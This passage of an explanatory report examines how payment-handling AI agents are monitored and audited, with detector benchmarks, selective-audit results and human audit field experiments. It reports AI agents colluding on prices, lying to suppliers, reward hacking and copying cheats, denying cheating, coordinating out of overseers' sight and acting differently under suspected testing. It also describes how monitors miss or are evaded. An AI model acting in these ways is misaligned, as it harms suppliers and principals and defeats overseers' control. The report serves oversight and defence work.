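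Recall also depends on how many false alarms the operator accepts. The payment checks caught 26% of all attacks with a review budget of 1%, 44% with 5% or 10%, and 69% with 20%. The 5% and 10% results match, presumably because the scores are so coarse that both budgets led to nearly the same threshold. The results by class imply a slightly lower recall at 10%, about 39%. With either recall, fewer than 1% of the fraud alerts would be correct if one session in a thousand were fraudulent.

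### Why a jailbreak scanner scored zero

Companies that use AI agents may already have security tools that read a model's text. Srivastava and Paul tried one of them, NVIDIA's open-source scanner garak, on the four classes in the agent family. They used its detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to abandon its restrictions, and the detectors caught none of the four classes.

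The authors tested the scanner on three sentences to check that it worked. It scored a harmless explanation 0 and a well-known jailbreak phrase 1. It also gave 0 to a sentence in which an agent plans to split a purchase into three to stay under a limit. That score was correct, because the scanner looks for attempts to remove the model's restrictions and the sentence contains only a plan to misuse a payment. But a company that relied on the scanner to protect payments would be unprotected against all four classes.

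A language model given a list of grading criteria produced nearly the opposite scores, 0.95 for the splitting plan and 0 for the jailbreak phrase. It caught an average of 26% of the fraud across the four classes but also flagged 13.3% of honest reasoning. A set of text patterns written for the study caught 20% and flagged no honest reasoning in the benchmark. Flagging 13.3% of sessions at random would also catch 13.3% of the fraud, so the simple patterns appear to perform better. However, they had an advantage because the same people wrote the patterns and the benchmark text. The patterns also raised no false alarms on 80 honest explanations from a model that had never seen them, so their true false-alarm rate is probably below 3.8%.

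The language model judge read only the agent's reasoning, so, as expected, it did worst when the payment contradicted the agent's stated intention, catching 5% of these cases. In the full benchmark, with payment checks added and a 10% review budget, the system caught 59% of them.

### When a review costs more than the payment

Srivastava and Paul assume that a person can review an alert for $1, which is 143 times the median payment of $0.007. They put the cost of running their detectors over the test traffic at $130 in one calculation and $138 in another, to protect payments worth $18. Even with reviews at ten cents, the cost is $24. They then keep the error rates and the $1 review and vary the size of the payments:

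| Median payment | Cost as a multiple of the money protected |
|---|---|
| $0.007 | 7.2 |
| $0.05 | 1.2 |
| $0.50 | 0.30 |
| $5 | 0.22 |
| $500 | 0.21 |

The reported break-even point is near $0.05, and interpolating between the reported figures gives about $0.06. Above $0.50, most of the remaining cost comes from fraud that the detectors miss.

This calculation favors the detectors in two ways. First, it seems to include only the cost of reviewing false alarms, because the total rises by $118 for every dollar added to the price of a review, and 118 is 6.5% of the 1,821 honest sessions. A person or a program has to handle the correct alerts too. Second, and more importantly, it compares the cost with all the money that agents spend, but an operator benefits only from the losses it prevents. If 1% of payments were improper, and a monitor caught 44% of them while flagging 6.5% of the honest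 ones, about 6.4% of its alerts would be correct. A $1 review would then pay for itself only on payments above about $16, even if every correct alert saved the whole payment.

People therefore can't review tiny payments one at a time. Srivastava and Paul conclude that a person should examine an agent once the evidence against it justifies the cost. They don't say how much evidence that takes, but a rough calculation is possible for a seller that overcharges. Charging 30% above a list price of $0.007 adds $0.0021 per purchase. A $1 review that stops the overcharging pays for itself after about 480 purchases, or about 4,800 if only one review in ten finds a problem. An agent that buys once a second makes 4,800 purchases in 80 minutes, so its operator should review it quickly. For an agent that buys 20 times a day, the same review takes eight months to pay for itself. Pooling the evidence on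 a seller from all of the principal's agents would make sense, since they all benefit if the review succeeds.

Automated reviews are much cheaper, but they still cost too much to run on every payment of this size. *LatentRiskBench* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a language model audited one company's marketing agent for $0.0028 per action. That is 40% of the median payment, so auditing every purchase would save money only if the operator were otherwise losing over 40% of its spending. An ordinary program that compares a price with a list, or a purchase with past receipts, costs almost nothing to run and should come first.

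These results apply to payments that are tiny and irreversible. On a checkout system where the buyer authorises a purchase before the money moves, a monitor could compare the charge with a stored quote and stop an overcharge. Srivastava and Paul expect overcharging to be easier to detect on such a system, but they have no agent traffic from one. Where payments are reversible, they expect the dominant fraud to be principals getting their money back by falsely claiming that the agent acted without authority.

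### How far to trust the benchmark

The poor results are probably not due to a broken test, because the benchmark passed several checks. A classifier that saw only features that should be irrelevant, such as session length, could not identify any of the classes. Weakening the detector in stages produced five versions whose true order was known, and the benchmark ranked all five correctly. These checks do not show whether a better detector would succeed.

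With about 30 sessions per class, each percentage has a margin of error of up to 19 points. The true rate for structuring could be from about 34% to 72%, so the data don't establish a difference between it and the 43% rate for extra charges added in stages. The results on reasoning are based on even less varied data, because the 758 texts contain only 51 different strings.

The sessions are synthetic, and the production payments behind them came from only six agents. More data might not make the traffic much more representative. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* examined 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, on the blockchain Base over 280 days. In 85% of them, the money moved within one wallet or a group of linked wallets. A benchmark built from all this traffic would mostly represent operators moving their own money. According to the study, fraud detectors designed for people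 may also work poorly on agents, because honest agents produce the constant activity, regular timing and identical small amounts that are suspicious in many markets.

The evasive patterns in Agentic Commerce Bench are also fixed. A real fraudster who learned which payments trigger an alert would change tactics, so the 89% for gradually rising amounts is probably optimistic. The researchers have built a test in which the adversary adapts, but they have withheld it. They work for Gordon AI, a company in the field that may benefit if existing tools look inadequate. But they published their own detectors' failures along with the code, which an operator can use to try the simulated sellers on its own agent without spending any money.

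### Trained classifiers and fixed rules

A monitor can do better if it learns from known frauds. *Securing Agentic Commerce Through Behavior-Aware Fraud Detection and Cybersecurity* (Ogunsusi, 2026) assigned 1.3 million fraud-labeled synthetic card transactions to 1,422 simulated agents with spending limits and permissions. A classifier trained on part of the data, combined with rules about each agent's authority, rejected or sent to review 65% of fraudulent payments but only 1.03% of legitimate ones.

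Comparing this result with a recall of 44% and 6.5% of honest sessions flagged is unfair to Srivastava and Paul. This classifier had seen thousands of frauds from the same generator that produced its test, and a company whose agents have just started making payments has no such examples. The payments were also much larger, with fraudulent ones averaging about $540. The system escalated or rejected about 3,600 payments, of which roughly 27% were fraudulent, worth $672,000 in total. At $1 each, a person could review all 3,600 for about $3,600.

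Ogunsusi, who works in fraud risk at American Express, found that the rules rejected every payment outside an agent's permitted scope. But when an attacker had taken over a legitimate agent with valid credentials, the system approved 27% of the payments. These payments don't have to break any rule, so only a change in the agent's behaviour can reveal the takeover.

A fixed rule works better than a statistical score for clear violations. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested a program that checks the payee and the payment limits before a simulated bank executes a transfer. Without the program, 140 of 76,842 runs ended in a transfer to a payee that the policy didn't permit, compared with none of 69,297 runs with it. The program still let 25,370 payments through. The runs came from 790 sessions, so the result is compatible with a failure in up to 0.38% of sessions. Uchibeke's company develops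 the program, but the result is unsurprising because the program only has to compare a name with a list.

In Agentic Commerce Bench, by contrast, the detectors caught only 6% of substituted payees. A company whose agent pays known suppliers should therefore check payees against an approved list rather than rely on anomaly scores. An agent that constantly picks new sellers can't have a complete list, so the low detection rate is a problem for that agent.

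### Auditing every action or only some

A language model can also audit an agent's whole record, including the documents it read and the reasons it gave. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (October 2026) measured what is lost when the model audits only selected actions. The researchers replayed records of agents doing workplace tasks with files, web browsers and chat messages. For the selective audits, a simple program chose actions using rules about single actions and about sequences, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. The language model then judged each chosen action together with the steps before it.

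| Method | Harmful runs detected | Safe runs flagged | Audits per run | Tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 | 47,800 |
| Audit selected actions, before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 | 34,000 |
| Audit selected actions, after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 | 14,600 |

The tuned version cut the use of tokens, the pieces of text for which a model's provider charges, by 69%, but it missed a net seven more harmful runs out of 81. Most of its advantage over the untuned version came from a second language model, which repeatedly rewrote the selection rules and the auditor's instructions based on examples of missed harm and false alarms. An operator without such examples should expect results closer to those of the untuned version.

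The lower false positive rate is less certain than the savings. It means that four of 68 safe runs were flagged instead of eight. On an earlier validation set, the tuned version flagged 24% of safe runs, twice the share flagged before tuning. The detection rates also include runs that the researchers counted as detected only because the model's provider refused the audit. Without those refusals, the rate is at least 64.2% for full audits and at least 55.6% for selective ones.

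In ten harmful runs, the full audit raised an alarm but the selective audits did not. In five of these runs, the selection program had skipped the decisive action. Two of the skipped actions were mouse clicks, which the log recorded by button number and not by label, so the program could not determine what the agent had clicked. In the other five runs, the auditor saw the relevant actions but judged them too mildly.

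None of the tasks specifically tested payments, and more than half of the runs were harmful, so the detection rates won't transfer directly. But the method may suit payments better than general office work, because the selection program could pick every action that moves money, changes a payee or raises a limit, and a payment log can easily record all three. A false positive rate of 5.9% would still be a burden where harmful runs are rare.

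### What the monitor gets to read

Even a capable monitor fails if it reads only the agent's own account of its work. In *RAILS*, de Valois-Franklin and Bogdan (2026) asked nine language models to decide whether an agent had completed its work and should be paid. Some cases came in pairs with identical wording, one honest and one false. The models could not tell these apart from the text, and none approved the honest reports more often than the false ones.

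The models handled this uncertainty differently. Four never approved defective work on the agent's word alone, but they approved only 42% to 50% of the legitimate work. Gemini 2.5 Flash approved 97% of the defective work. When the evidence included a log that named the failed tests, all nine models caught every defect. The cases are synthetic, and the authors' company is developing a system for settling such questions. Still, a model that approves payments for data or parts needs the delivery record, and using a more careful model won't make up for a missing record.

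Sometimes the payment instruction doesn't contain enough information either. Cong and colleagues built pairs of office tasks that end in the same action, which is permitted in one case and a violation in the other. For example, an agent may send an order notification to the verified contact for that order, but not to somebody else's address that an earlier step attached. A language model that saw only the final action flagged 9% of the violations. When it also received the earlier steps and worked out who had approved what and where the message was going, it flagged 96% of the violations and wrongly flagged 6% of the harmless cases.

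The gap arises partly because the researchers chose cases in which the final action reveals almost nothing, but payments are often like this. A legitimate £800 payment to an account in the vendor master file can look the same as a fraudulent one to an account supplied by a fake email. Access to the history wasn't enough by itself, since a rule-based monitor that read the earlier steps without working out their combined effect still missed 92% of the violations. For payments, an ordinary program can do much of this work by looking up the approval, the order and the supplier's account before the language model assesses the payment.

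When several monitors approve a payment, they should read different records. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, found that requiring approvals based on independent records blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best vote-counting rule blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

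## Experiments with agents that handle money

How useful a monitor is depends partly on how often agents misuse money. Srivastava and Paul planted the attacks in their test traffic, so their results don't show how often an operator's own agents will collude, deceive or overspend. Other researchers have given agents simulated or real money and recorded what they did. Some ordered the agents to commit fraud, which shows what a model can do and whether it refuses. Others asked the agents only to run a business or finish a task. Misconduct in those experiments is better evidence of what an operator should expect.

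### Agents with orders to defraud

In *When AI Agents Collude Online*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2025) simulated a social network of 110 language-model agents. A hundred were benign users, each with an age, a gender and a personality. The other ten had instructions to trick as many of them as possible into transferring money. These ten started with 140 fraudulent posts about things like fake investments, jobs and prizes, and they could privately message victims and each other. Their instructions let them decide whether to cooperate.

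The models very rarely refused. Only Llama 3.1 405B often chose to do nothing, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the most reluctant of the others, refused 0.3% of the time. Their success varied much more:

| Model behind the fraudsters | Benign agents defrauded | Private conversations that ended in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 60% |
| Claude 4.0 Sonnet | 17% | 77% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17% | 64% |
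| DeepSeek-V3 | 11% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 11% |

DeepSeek-R1 was less persuasive in private than either Claude model but defrauded more than twice as many agents. Ren and colleagues attribute the higher fraud rate to its activity in public, where its fraudsters wrote 1,548 comments, compared with 193 by GPT-4o's fraudsters, and kept their posts visible to more users. Activity alone wasn't enough, since Qwen 2.5 72B wrote more posts than DeepSeek-R1 and defrauded only 2% of the benign agents.

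When the researchers stopped fraudster agents running on DeepSeek-R1 from colluding by sharing information privately, the share of benign agents defrauded fell from 41% to 17%. This supports restricting what agents in different payment roles can send each other, although a company's agents would not normally all be under orders to steal.

The victims' model mattered at least as much. Fraudster agents running on DeepSeek-V3 cheated 11% of the benign agents when the benign agents ran on Qwen 2.5 32B, 4% when they ran on the larger Qwen 2.5 72B, and 1% when they ran on DeepSeek-V3. A company that saves money by giving payment authority to a small model may therefore lose more to fraud. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and both fraudsters and victims have since improved, so the rates themselves are a poor guide to current agents.

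Adding benign agents also reduced the share defrauded, from 12% of 100 to 7.5% of 200 and 1.4% of 500. The number of victims rose from 12 to 15 before falling to 7, so the share first fell only because there were more agents.

Longer conversations led to more fraud. DeepSeek-R1's success rate rose from 11% after five rounds to 27% after ten and 60% after forty. The 60% figure equals its overall rate, so these may be running totals, which can only go up. Even so, a limit of ten rounds would have prevented more than half of the successful frauds, unless the fraudsters had responded by asking for money sooner.

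Ren and colleagues then tried three countermeasures against DeepSeek-V3's fraudsters:

| Countermeasure | Benign agents defrauded | Private conversations that ended in fraud |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 45.8% |
| Warning labels on posts and in private chats | 10% | 50.0% |
| A monitor that bans suspicious accounts | 3% | 6.7% |
| All benign agents warn each other | 2% | 12.5% |

The benefit of the warning labels is doubtful. Without any countermeasure, the share defrauded was 11%, 12% or 15% in different parts of the study, so a fall from 15% to 10% could easily be chance. The evidence that the fraudsters adapted to the warnings may also be weak. Ren and colleagues infer this from a rise from 45.8% to 50.0% in private chats, but those rates match 11 and 12 frauds in 24 conversations. If there were that few conversations, the rise reflects only one more fraud.

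The other two countermeasures had effects too large to dismiss in this way. The monitor, a language model that scored each account on its public activity, caught 74.5% of the fraudsters and flagged none of the 100 benign agents. With so few benign agents, the true false positive rate could still be about 3%. If fraud were rare, false alerts would then far outnumber correct ones. The fraudsters also advertised their schemes in public, which an agent that approves a fake invoice does not need to do.

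Sharing warnings worked almost as well when only half of the benign agents took part. Companies could similarly warn each other about suppliers that have cheated their agents, and these warnings would help regardless of which models the companies use.

### A manager agent in a real shop

In 2025 Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month. The model sold goods below cost and gave discounts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude ran a store and lost money*. Nobody had instructed it to waste money, but customers, who were Anthropic employees, talked it into many of the losses, including selling tungsten cubes for much less than they cost.

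Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models and better tools. The shopkeeping agent, Claudius, could now see what each item had cost. Its manager, a second agent called Seymour Cash, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. A person still confirmed every purchase from a supplier, so the two agents mainly controlled money through prices, discounts, refunds and store credit.

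Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many, an approval rate of roughly 89%. The rate alone doesn't prove that Cash supervised badly, because a manager whose clerk makes mostly sensible requests would also approve most of them. Anthropic doesn't report what share of the bad requests Cash approved.

After Cash arrived, the shop's discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A discount gives up part of an item's price, whereas the refunds and credits gave up all of it. A company that measured only discounts would have considered the manager a success. The remedy, similar to the one for structuring, is to add up everything a customer receives, whatever the agents call it.

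Anthropic suspects that the shop became profitable despite the manager. It says that Cash, unsurprisingly, shared many of Claudius's blind spots, since both ran on the same model. For example, when an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. The supervisor in Tirole's model has to be bribed to approve something it should refuse, but both agents were ready to approve this contract without a bribe.

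The experiment can't establish how much of this came from the shared model. Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during the same period, and it fixed some of Cash's faults with firmer instructions. It also didn't try a manager built on another company's model, which might have been just as eager to please. The result is consistent with the studies of correlated errors.

Mandatory procedures worked better than the manager. Anthropic required Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before answering customers. This led to higher prices and more realistic promises. Like the three-way match, such a checklist doesn't depend on the agent's tendency to please a superior.

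Determined people could still manipulate the agents. In December 2025 Anthropic let Wall Street Journal reporters test a shop agent that had its own manager. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the shop agent received $1,000 and ordered a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish. The sums in these shops are small compared with a company's supplier payments. *Safety Report August 2025*, from Andon Labs, which runs the shops with Anthropic, covers seven machines with a little over $14,000 in sales.

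### Agents told to make money

Andon Labs also runs *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and a vending machine and manages the business for a year. The model chooses suppliers, negotiates by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and is scored by its final bank balance. Some of the simulated suppliers are adversarial, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. In a competitive version, the Arena, several models run machines at the same location.

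Models have become much better at Vending-Bench. Claude Opus 4.6 led in February 2026 with an average balance of about $8,000, Futurism reported. By September, GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515 and GPT-6 Sol $14,428, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). These balances measure competence, but Andon Labs also reads the models' messages, which contain a good deal of misconduct that nobody requested.

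The experiment pushed the models strongly in that direction. According to Futurism, they were told to maximise profits at all costs, and the score counts only money. An accounts-payable agent with a written policy and a duty to pay suppliers fairly might behave better, but plenty of companies will give agents little more than a financial target.

Several models tried to fix prices. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed to two competitors that none of them sell a drink below $2.15, when each was paying $1.50 for it. The others agreed, and GPT-5.6 Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026, quoting TechCrunch). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that in the same month's tests, Claude Opus 5 noted that price-fixing could violate American antitrust law but later moved towards similar arrangements. Claude Opus 5 also broke 11 truces, compared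 with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

How often agents collude depends on the model and the setting. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 formed cartels in nine of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. In the Arena, where it competed against Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was the only model to start price collusion. In September, none of the three newly tested models colluded in four Arena games, but that is too few games to show that they never would.

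Competing agents gain by breaking their agreements with each other, because every customer one of them loses goes to another. Paying and approving agents that share a principal and a target have no such incentive. The vending cartels are therefore evidence that agents will propose improper agreements, but not that such agreements would collapse inside a company.

Deception of suppliers has persisted more than collusion. All three of September's models deceived suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about terms they had already agreed, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 adopted a written policy of concealing duplicate shipments. Two months earlier, Opus 5 had made up competitors' quotes during negotiations.

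These schemes all enriched the principal at someone else's expense, but most accounting controls look for money leaving the company improperly. The records could still expose some of the deception. Unpaid goods appear as a warehouse receipt with no matching payment, and a duplicate shipment appears as more stock than anyone ordered. A company would find both by comparing its ledger with the supplier's monthly statement. An invented quote leaves no trace in the ledger, but an auditor can ask to see the email it supposedly came from.

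Misconduct doesn't appear necessary for good results. GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in April with "clean tactics", while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). The description comes from Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5, though he was citing Andon Labs' results. Opus 5.5 deceived suppliers and earned an average of $9,235, less than its predecessor. However, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that this better-behaved model also made less money. An operator can't tell from a model's profits in such a test whether it was honest, and has to read its messages to find out.

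### Cheating that one agent learns from another

If agents share a workspace, one agent's shortcut can become common practice. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six models. "Reward hacking" means cheating on a task to pass an automated check. Nobody told the agents to cheat, but in one experiment they learned that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted. In the first round, when they had no examples from teammates to copy, 33% cheated.

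Seeing examples of cheating made agents far more likely to cheat. Of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too, although they rarely cheated when working alone. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen none. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

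Rejecting the cheat offered little protection. Most agents copied a cheat labelled "rejected", and 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer had turned one down. This suggests that a payment monitor should not post blocked requests where other agents can read them. If a gateway refuses a split purchase and records the details in a shared log, another agent may copy the attempt. The tasks did not involve payments, however. A spending limit enforced by conventional software would stop a copied attempt as easily as the original, but approvals that depend on a language model's judgement lack that safeguard.

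Telling agents to work separately may also not be enough to keep them apart. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had coordinated on an unsanctioned message board. A company that wants its paying and approving agents to work separately should check that they don't share any folders, tools or notes files.

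### Cheating rates by model

Agents built on different models cheat at very different rates. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of its own safety tests. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures cheating as the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. It covers 20 models, and Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives results for several others alongside those on its front page:

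| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so it might be about as honest as GPT-6.2 Sol or about as dishonest as Gemini 4 Neon. The margins are still too small to explain the gap between the top and bottom of the table. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

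An operator choosing a model for payments might reasonably prefer one near the top, but these rates are only a loose guide to misuse of funds, partly because the tasks reward a different kind of shortcut. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was using. An accounts-payable agent might do something comparable by approving a backlog of invoices without reading them. But sending money to the wrong account is a very different failure, and an agent could be prone to one and not the other.

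Many losses, such as those from hidden text in an invoice, also involve no cheating by the agent. Models ranked differently on Gray Swan's separate test of resistance to such text. Faisal notes that Google's newest Gemini models were among the most resistant, though they cheated more often than the best OpenAI and Anthropic models. A buyer that looked only at cheating could choose a model that is easier for outsiders to deceive.

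A low cheating rate does not guarantee honest dealing either. Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, yet both deceived suppliers on Vending-Bench. Users' complaints also suggest that cheating is a small part of the problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving, and labels 43.4% of them as overeagerness (doing more than the user asked), 6.0% as reward hacking and 1.4% as misuse of credentials. These proportions are rough, because nobody has verified the reports and a language model sorted them. But people presumably report what bothers them, and overeagerness bothers them most. An overeager agent with payment authority could buy things nobody wanted.

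A model that cheats on tasks where cheating does little harm may also cheat where it does serious harm. *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* reports that GPT-4.1's rate of successful cheating on tasks with serious harm rose from 28% to 78% after it was trained to cheat on low-harm tasks. The tasks were synthetic and similar in structure, so the cheating probably carried over more easily than it would from coding to payments. A company that retrains a model on its own records should still make sure that those records don't reward shortcuts.

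An agent that has cheated may not admit it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks without prompting any of them to cheat. All five cheated, and most wouldn't admit it when asked. AISI used a language model to detect the cheating and regards its figures as lower bounds because that monitor may have missed some cases. Forensic accountants often finish an investigation by interviewing the suspect, who may confess when shown the evidence. Questioning an agent takes little effort, but its denial is very weak evidence that it didn't cheat.

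### Whether agents behave differently under observation

Employees often behave better when they think somebody is checking, and there are signs that some models do too. After testing Opus 4.8, Andon Labs (2026) called it more aligned than earlier Claude models and "Scared of getting caught". If fear of detection restrained the model, it might behave worse where it expects no checks. This would fit Okamoto and colleagues' finding that one model followed a purchasing rule much less often when enforcement looked weak. But the phrase is Andon Labs' interpretation of the model's messages, and a model that had simply learned to be careful might write similar messages.

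An agent's suspicion that it is being tested can also distort the results. According to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, Claude Fable 5.2 recognised Vending-Bench in November and recalled details from the paper about it. The model suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy and customers' complaints were staged, placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices, and finished twelfth. Its suspicion was partly justified, because the simulation does include dishonest suppliers and sudden refund demands.

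An operator can't tell from such a run how the model would treat real suppliers. The model may be more honest in a test than in live use, or it may mistake a real supplier's complaint for a test and ignore it. Trials that use the company's own past invoices and the same software as the live system would be harder to recognise as tests than a published benchmark. The operator should also compare the agent's conduct in the trial with its conduct in the first months of real payments, and investigate any marked change.

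Training may teach a model to evade oversight even if the training tasks contain none. When researchers retrained GPT-4.1 using only tasks without oversight, its success rate at cheating that required evading oversight rose from 23% to 50%. Developers therefore can't assume that a model that learned to cheat in unmonitored work will stop once a monitor is in place.

None of these experiments measured how much a payment monitor's recall falls when agents know about it. The 74.5% recall in Ren and colleagues' simulation is probably optimistic because the fraudsters had no stated instruction to avoid the monitor. The results for the fixed attacks in Agentic Commerce Bench are probably optimistic too. An operator should therefore rely most on controls that work even when the agent fully understands them, such as a list of approved payees or a cap on total spending.

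## Field experiments on auditing people who spend money

Organisations that suspect fraud tend to audit more, so comparing organisations is a poor way to learn whether monitoring changes spenders' behaviour. Economists have avoided this problem by assigning audits at random or by studying audits whose timing was largely unrelated to suspected theft. Their results are the strongest causal evidence that monitoring works, but they all concern people, not AI agents.

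Deterrence works only on a payer with something to lose, and an AI agent may have nothing to lose. An operator therefore needs to know how much of each experiment's result came from deterrence and how much from finding and correcting improper payments.

### Announced audits of village roads in Indonesia

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages on Java that were each about to surface a dirt road. A government programme gave a typical village about $8,800, and an elected local team bought the materials and hired the workers. The government's audit agency normally examined about 4% of such projects. After the programme awarded the money but before construction began, Olken's staff told villages in randomly chosen subdistricts that the agency would certainly audit them.

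To measure the theft, a separate team of engineers dug ten holes in each road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. They also collected local prices and asked workers about their wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village had reported spending. Because some material always disappears during construction, the team also built four short test roads to measure normal losses.

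About 27.7% of the reported spending was missing in villages without the announcement and 19.2% in villages with it. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 6% of the time. Comparing villages only within similar groups, which loses some of the data, gives a fall of 4.8 percentage points instead of 8.5. The estimates agree better when culverts, retaining walls and other small structures are included, at 8.6 to 9.1 points. The audits very probably reduced theft, but the size of the reduction is less certain.

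Nearly all of this effect came from deterrence. The engineers took their measurements before the final audits, so those audits can't have recovered any of the money. The agency had also audited one village in each chosen subdistrict during construction, but these villages did not differ significantly from the ones still waiting for their audit.

Even when villages were certain to be audited, almost a fifth of the spending remained unexplained. The auditors reported problems in 90% of villages, but these were usually faulty paperwork, such as a badly kept ledger or a skipped tender, and hardly ever proof of theft. Prosecutions were rare. But the auditors presented their findings at a public village meeting, which mattered most to politicians. Missing spending fell to about 6% where the village head faced an election within two years. In terms of the audit condition given earlier, the audit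 probability was 100%, but the chance of proof was low and the penalty depended on local politics.

This deterrent effect wouldn't carry over directly to AI agents, because they don't face elections. Paperwork quality, one of the auditors' clues, might not carry over either. Villages with better paperwork had less money missing, but an agent can produce complete paperwork for both honest and fraudulent purchases. The engineers' method would carry over because, like the three-way match, it doesn't depend on the payer's motives.

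### Theft that moved, and monitors who relaxed

The auditors inspected the accounts and the construction site but did not check who had been hired. About 30% of the households surveyed had someone working on the road for pay. The audits raised this share by about 14 percentage points among relatives of the project's head and 8 percentage points among relatives of village officials. Olken suspects that officials replaced some of the theft with nepotism, but notes that they may have hired relatives they trusted to do good work. The nepotism explanation has some support because the audits did not similarly increase hiring among villagers with many social connections, who should also have been reliable workers.

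The people who run an agent could respond in the same way. If a company audits payments but not the choice of suppliers, an employee who can no longer submit fake invoices might tell the agent to favour a friend's firm. The firm would deliver real goods, and every invoice would match its order.

Olken also tested villagers as monitors. In some villages, his staff distributed hundreds of invitations to the meetings where the project team had to account for the money, and in others they attached anonymous comment forms to the invitations. The invitations raised attendance by about 40%, but neither version reduced total missing spending by more than about three percentage points, which could be chance. The invitations reduced missing wages by 14 to 22 percentage points, perhaps because workers came to the meetings to claim their pay.

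The comment forms reduced missing spending by roughly 5 to 9 percentage points when schools handed them out, but had no effect when neighbourhood heads did, apparently because the heads gave them to people who were likely to praise the project. A company that relies on suppliers to report an agent's mistakes will also get a skewed set of reports, because suppliers who haven't been paid will complain but those who were paid twice may keep quiet. If the agent reads the suppliers' emails, the company also needs a separate complaints address that the agent can't filter, whatever the agent's motives are.

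Later work on the same experiment suggests that monitors can make each other less effective. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, found that villagers' participation greatly reduced missing spending where there was no audit, but had no effect where there was one. They argue that villagers make less effort when they can leave the job to auditors. Adding a second monitor won't change how a program compares invoices with orders, but the employee who approves the program's results may check them less carefully.

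The audits cost about $335 per village and reduced theft by an estimated $468. Auditing fewer villages might have been better value. Olken suggests that an audit probability of 25% or 50% might capture most of the benefit. He cites an experiment in call centres by Nagin and colleagues, in which each increase in monitoring achieved less than the one before. The road experiment lasted only one construction season, and officials who met the same auditors every year might learn to bribe them.

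### Theft alerts in American restaurants

Restaurant theft is closer to what a payment monitor looks for, because it leaves traces in transaction records. In a scheme called the "wagon wheel", a customer pays cash for a drink, and the waiter then moves the drink to the bill of a new customer who has ordered the same thing. The till records only one drink, so the waiter can keep the first customer's cash. Restaurant Guard, a product from the technology company NCR, searches the records for such patterns and sends managers a weekly report naming the waiters involved.

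Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2013), in *Cleaning House*, followed 392 restaurants in five chains as they adopted NCR's theft-detection software. Installation was not random, but its timing depended on the installers' schedule and was only weakly related to earlier theft or sales, so the researchers could compare restaurants that already had the software with those still waiting. NCR also ran the software on older records, which gave a measure of theft before managers saw any alerts.

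Flagged theft fell by $24 a week per restaurant, or 22%. The drop grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third. Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, or about 7%. Flagged theft averaged only $108 a week, so even eliminating all of it could not explain the increase in revenue.

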